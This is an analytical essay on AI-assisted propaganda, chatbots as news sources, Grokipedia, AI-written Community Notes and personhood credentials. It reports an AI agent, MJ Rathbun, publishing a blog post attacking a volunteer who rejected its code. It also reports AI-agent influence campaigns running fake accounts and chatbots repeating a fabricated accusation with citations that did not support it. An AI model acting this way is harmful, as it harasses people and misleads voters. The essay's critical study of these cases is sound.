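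In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied one Russian-backed site before and after it adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site doubled its output while its articles remained as persuasive as before.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged polish and engagement, while Wack and colleagues looked at whether the articles could persuade readers. An article can be persuasive to those who read it even if it is clumsily written or few people see it. It is safest to read DiResta's phrase about quality as a statement about what AI makes possible.

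The technology has also advanced since the Graphika report. In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and filled them with posts, with very little human involvement, though the campaigns were still crude. A month later, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that officials feared foreign governments would target the midterm elections with such tools, though it was not clear that they were doing so.

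### Changing the subject

Propaganda can succeed without persuading anyone if it changes what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub tried to measure this in a paper for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who co-wrote the paper.

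Linvill calls the method "narrative laundering". The campaign invents a story and places it somewhere online. Influencers working for the campaign then pass it to communities that want to believe it, much as they would promote a product for a marketing company. Finally, ordinary people repeat the story without knowing where it came from. In one example, Zelenskyy's wife supposedly spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a sales employee fired. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* traces that story to the Nigerian news website The Nation, other African sites and social media.

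The stories were unusually easy to track because they contained words that almost nobody had previously used about Zelenskyy. Before the campaign launched its story about a yacht, for instance, the share of X posts that mentioned both him and a yacht was close to zero. The researchers could therefore track 11 stories over a year and a half by counting posts instead of reading millions of them, and they checked a large sample to make sure the counts were accurate. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of X posts about Zelenskyy.

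That is a large share for a made-up story, but a post mentioning Cartier might come from a believer, a critic or one of the campaign's own accounts. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, and a fabrication that nobody noticed is much less likely to be documented. The average for everything Storm-1516 produced may well be lower than 8%.

The study is one of the clearest illustrations of DiResta's account of niche propaganda, because the influencers were valuable to the campaign for their access to receptive communities. The campaign also resembles the hidden sponsorship of American influencers, except that the sponsor was a foreign state rather than a candidate. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people are posting about for what the public believes.

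### From a viral video to federal action

DiResta described a similar route into government in *Shopping for Receipts*, a newsletter post of 6 January 2026. In her account, a viral video about Somali-run daycares triggered federal action. The post builds on one from two weeks earlier, in which she argued that the rumour mill and the propaganda machine had fused. By this she meant that online claims reach political leaders, who lend them credibility and turn them into political reality, whether or not they are true. Her example was a college student whom a mob on X had falsely accused of mass murder after the shootings at Brown University and MIT, before the police had identified a suspect.

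The daycare case adds officials to DiResta's 2024 model of influencer, algorithm and crowd. Officials can open an investigation or withhold public money, which the other three cannot. An official who responds to a viral claim also gives the crowd a reason to think it was right.

"Triggered" may overstate the video's role, however. Officials may have learned of the problem from the video and acted on it, or they may have already wanted to act and found the video a convenient occasion. The order of events fits both explanations equally well. Internal documents from before the video appeared could help separate the two, as could a comparison with similar videos that spread just as widely but got no response. The creator has some power in either case, but much less in the second. Whether the allegations were true is a separate question, because true and false accusations can spread in the same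 way.

We also can't tell from a single case how often this happens, because researchers write about the videos that reached Washington and nobody keeps a list of those that didn't. In their experiment, Chmel and colleagues could measure the average change among thousands of young adults under conditions they had set, but their method would miss a video that didn't change public opinion but reached one official with the power to act on it.

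## AI systems and safeguards on live platforms: who decides what counts as reliable

DiResta's essay describes publics that no longer share sources, and the only remedy it offers is awareness of the incentives. Since 2023, chatbots have begun answering questions about the news, and volunteers and AI programs now attach corrections to posts on the largest platforms. These answers and corrections could each give people who follow rival creators the same account of an event. Whether that happens depends largely on which sources the AI systems use and who approves their output.

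### Chatbots as a common source

The journalist Eric Levitz argued in Vox in March 2026 that chatbots may restore a shared account of the facts. Commercial incentives give his argument some support, because a company that sells one chatbot to everybody has a reason not to take sides, whereas a newsletter writer profits from agreeing with a narrow audience. People also seem to want chatbots to check facts for them. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports an estimate by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that users on X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025, though some of those requests were jokes.

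DiResta had argued the opposite in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* in November 2025. She thinks whoever decides which sources a machine treats as reliable also decides what people learn from it, so political factions will fight over the list of sources or build their own machines with different lists. One of her examples is the answer engine on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform. In a few hours of testing, it cited almost nothing but Fox News and three other right-leaning outlets.

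Yet when she asked it whether the 2020 election was stolen, it answered no, because the Fox articles it relied on acknowledged that the election wasn't stolen. A very partisan list of sources still produced the true answer to one of the most divisive questions in American politics, but only because one outlet on the list had published it.

### What Grokipedia changed

Grokipedia is a better test of DiResta's argument because researchers can compare it with Wikipedia article by article. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an encyclopedia written by Grok, after Musk called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles. Most hardly gave a different account from Wikipedia's, since some 56% carried a notice saying that the content came from Wikipedia and had text very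 close to the original.

The other articles differed more, and 11.7% of them cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia as a whole cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

Musk's supporters could fairly object that this comparison relies on a list they dispute. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used reliability scores that combine several outside expert ratings. The gap was smaller on this measure, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations going to sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1, against 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Sites with the lowest scores made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations.

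Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, examined slant instead of sources. They had four AI models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia tended to flatter politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia tended to flatter socially liberal ones, so Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. The percentages depend heavily on which model is judging, since Claude rated only 25% of articles as neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. The ranking is more reliable because all four models rated Wikipedia as less biased, even Grok, though by a tiny margin.

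That last result mildly supports Levitz's view, because a model from Musk's own company did not prefer Musk's encyclopedia. DiResta's complaint about correcting errors is harder to answer. The Grokipedia entry about her repeated the false claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets, and she could only report it to a chatbot, which took about two weeks to fix it. On Wikipedia she could have argued her case publicly with human editors. Grokipedia still has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but other chatbots have cited it, so its errors can reach people who never visit the site.

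### When no reliable source exists yet

A chatbot can also be wrong when no one has manipulated its sources. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy.

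Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the council's article, attributes such failures to a "data void", a period when a claim is circulating but nobody has yet published a reliable rebuttal.

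Google and Microsoft had no evident reason to favour the story, so this problem differs from the one DiResta described. It should also be temporary, because chatbots can draw on a rebuttal once somebody publishes it. But a rumour can do much of its damage in the first day, and in this case voting had already started.

Filling a gap in the record also takes few resources. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site whose founder used AI agents to compile dossiers on thousands of candidates and hoped that chatbots would read them. In the reporters' tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. The site resembles a media-of-one whose audience is chatbots. It doesn't need loyal followers or outrage to attract them, which removes one of the pressures in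 DiResta's theory, but it also has no newsroom.

Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* is more critical, reporting that Forum AI found material flaws in about 90% of chatbot answers on the midterms. Its author is one of Forum AI's experts. The definition of a flaw is broad, covering partisan lean and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors, so the figure does not mean that 90% of answers were false. Chatbots probably do most to narrow the divide when the facts are old and well documented. They are least dependable on breaking news, where creators also compete hardest.

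### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes requires people who usually disagree to accept the same correction, but they don't have to agree on which sources to trust. A contributor writes a short note under a post, normally with a link to evidence, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0.

An algorithm then separates notes that people find useful from notes that merely help their side. It doesn't ask raters about their politics. It gives similar viewpoint scores to people who have rated past notes alike, and according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, those scores line up closely with left and right. In simplified form, the algorithm explains each rating as follows:

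rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The final term accounts for support that comes from only one side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness score, and the note appears publicly if that score passes a threshold.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. Leaving out the first two terms and setting the threshold at 0.6 keeps the sums simple. The numbers are illustrative.

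| | Left: "helpful" | Right: "helpful" | Total | Helpfulness | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 0.7 | 0 |

Note A has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, which give the average rating of 1 from the left (0.5 + 0.5) and 0 from the right (0.5 − 0.5). Note A stays hidden even though it has more supporters than note B, which appears.

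The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when ratings are scarce, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a separate filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. Most notes never get a verdict. Those that appear do seem to work. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Of the problems in DiResta's essay, Community Notes addresses false claims. It can identify a misleading post by a real person or a fake one, but it doesn't change the reasons for posting it.

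### AI programs as note writers

X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025, and Li and Bakker ran one for three months starting that November. It used Grok to search for evidence and an OpenAI model to write the notes, and it published 1,614 of them. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

Raters near the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than human volunteers' notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters showed a similar preference. Li and Bakker stress that the advantage extended across the political spectrum, but they estimate it at only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. This gives little reason to hope that AI will win over the people who most distrust fact-checkers, though the AI did no worse with right-leaning raters than the volunteers did.

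The AI's notes appeared publicly 13% of the time, compared with 18% for human notes. Li and Bakker blame timing, since AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Raters thought the AI's sources were better and its language less biased, but they more often called its notes unnecessary, partly because it tried to correct jokes. R Street Institute found that AI notes appeared about twice as often as human ones, 18.0% compared with 8.9%, but it compared all notes on the platform, and AI and human writers choose different posts.

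These figures measure whether people accept a note, not whether it is true. A draft can also do harm while people are still judging it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an inaccurate AI-written note about the No Kings protests that spread as a screenshot before it had enough ratings.

Indicator found that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In October, DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported in *Briefing* (2026) that X itself ran six accounts that had written 55% of the notes rated helpful in September. Indicator's earlier description of the people behind AI notes as a small group of hobbyists and researchers turned out to be largely wrong.

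X's engineers reply that their AI note writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as everyone else's, and that human raters still decide what appears. These points matter, but X can search its own posts and run its own models without paying the fees an outsider would. In June its writer drafted about 240,000 notes to get some 3,600 approved. Twitter created the system to give up some of its power over what counts as misinformation, but the company has regained part of that power because volunteers can only approve or reject notes that have already been written.

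### Sixty notes and no correction

The requirement for agreement failed badly after the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. A rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press feed had updated one group of candidates about a minute before the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival.

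In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked a rumour about the election, but none of the 60 appeared, even though they had plenty of ratings. Even a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration had called the claim false. DiResta concludes that a faction committed to a rumour can veto its correction.

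Her conclusion seems right, though the remedy is less obvious. A lower threshold would have let the corrections through, but would also help a partisan majority publish misleading notes on other subjects. Eight of the 60 notes defended the rumour. Professional fact-checkers could have labelled the posts without waiting for agreement, as happened in 2020, but many believers in the rumour would have dismissed them as biased.

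X's AI writer may not close this gap. Before drafting a note, it estimates whether the post is likely to end up with an approved one, and it skips many posts that are not. This saves volunteers' time but probably steers the writer away from the claims that divide them most. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) suggests that the Los Angeles case was not isolated. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the US with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that about a quarter of the notes in the month before the midterms concerned US politics. Many notes offered opinions or needless context instead of checking a fact.

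DiResta then tried writing notes herself, using a bot that looks for requests about American elections and drafts corrections for her to approve. She therefore competes, on a small scale, with the X writer she criticises. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published in October 2026, she reports that finding the facts was unexpectedly hard. Many state and local government websites block bots, and an official may answer a rumour in a Facebook post that her bot can't retrieve. The bot then has to wait for a journalist to publish the same information. She could pay for access to posts on X, but that would mean "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

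The blocked websites can at least be fixed. Institutions that follow DiResta and Kleinfeld's advice on new media should also publish official answers where machines can read them. This would make more facts available, but it would not have persuaded the raters in Los Angeles.

### Proving that somebody is there

Fake accounts need a different remedy. Jackson and Hendrix mention a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down, and AI agents now make such networks easier to run. In her June 2026 Noema essay, *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta argues for personhood credentials, which she and other researchers proposed in 2024.

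An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. It might scan an iris, inspect a passport or ask existing members to vouch for the applicant. The person then uses the credential to prove to a website that they are human, without giving a name. Cryptography lets the site confirm only this fact, and each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites cannot combine their records to track someone across the internet.

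DiResta wants to extend the idea to AI agents. Her example is MJ Rathbun, an agent that offered code to a free software project. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure, and its operator stayed hidden. Under her proposal, an agent would carry proof that a particular person had authorised it to do particular things and could withdraw that authority, so someone would be answerable for the harm it did.

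Credentials would work best on sites that turn away agents without them. They would do little about blogs, because anyone can publish one without permission. More importantly, credentials address false identity, and the propagandists in the 2023 essay are real people. Crowder, Mercola and Taibbi could prove they are human, and so could the influencers whom campaigns pay in secret. A credential might even make a dishonest creator look more trustworthy.

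DiResta takes the objections about privacy and exclusion seriously. Fingerprints fade with manual work, and nobody can replace them after a data breach. Failures of India's biometric identity system have reportedly kept people from food rations. Identity systems also get used beyond their original purpose. The US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to track benefit payments, and cards carried a warning against using it for identification, yet it became a de facto national identifier. Private issuers also have problems. The founder of one, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs".

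In response, she proposes many issuers and several kinds of proof, with ways to recover a lost credential. Sites should ask for the least information they need, and much of the internet should require no proof at all. Having many issuers addresses exclusion well, but it weakens the guarantee that each person counts once. Somebody with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on a site that accepts them all, though that is still far better than thousands. Her reply on gradual expansion is less convincing, because the warning on the Social Security card was also a sensible principle and it failed.

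Public reluctance may limit the scheme anyway. In a November 2025 survey that DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media.

### The income that rewards division

Rules requiring creators to disclose paid posts address the money more directly, but they only expose hidden sponsors and don't affect subscriptions. Letting people choose their own feed filters might do more. On the social network Bluesky, users can pick feeds that other people have designed. If readers chose feeds that favour local reporting or posts that both left and right find useful, outrage would be a less reliable way for creators to find subscribers.

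Someone who already pays a writer for agreeing with them may well want a feed that offers more agreement. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta worried that people were already moving to platforms that matched their politics. Decentralised networks, which no single company controls, make such moves easier. They protect users from an owner like Musk, but when a community leaves for its own network, a system like Community Notes loses opposing raters it needs.

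One of the few effective responses in Los Angeles came from the prediction market Kalshi, which eventually asked the influencers it was paying to delete posts that cast doubt on the election. Community Notes was still showing no correction at the time. A sponsor can ask for deletions when a rumour threatens its reputation, but subscribers who pay a writer because they believe the rumour have no reason to do so.
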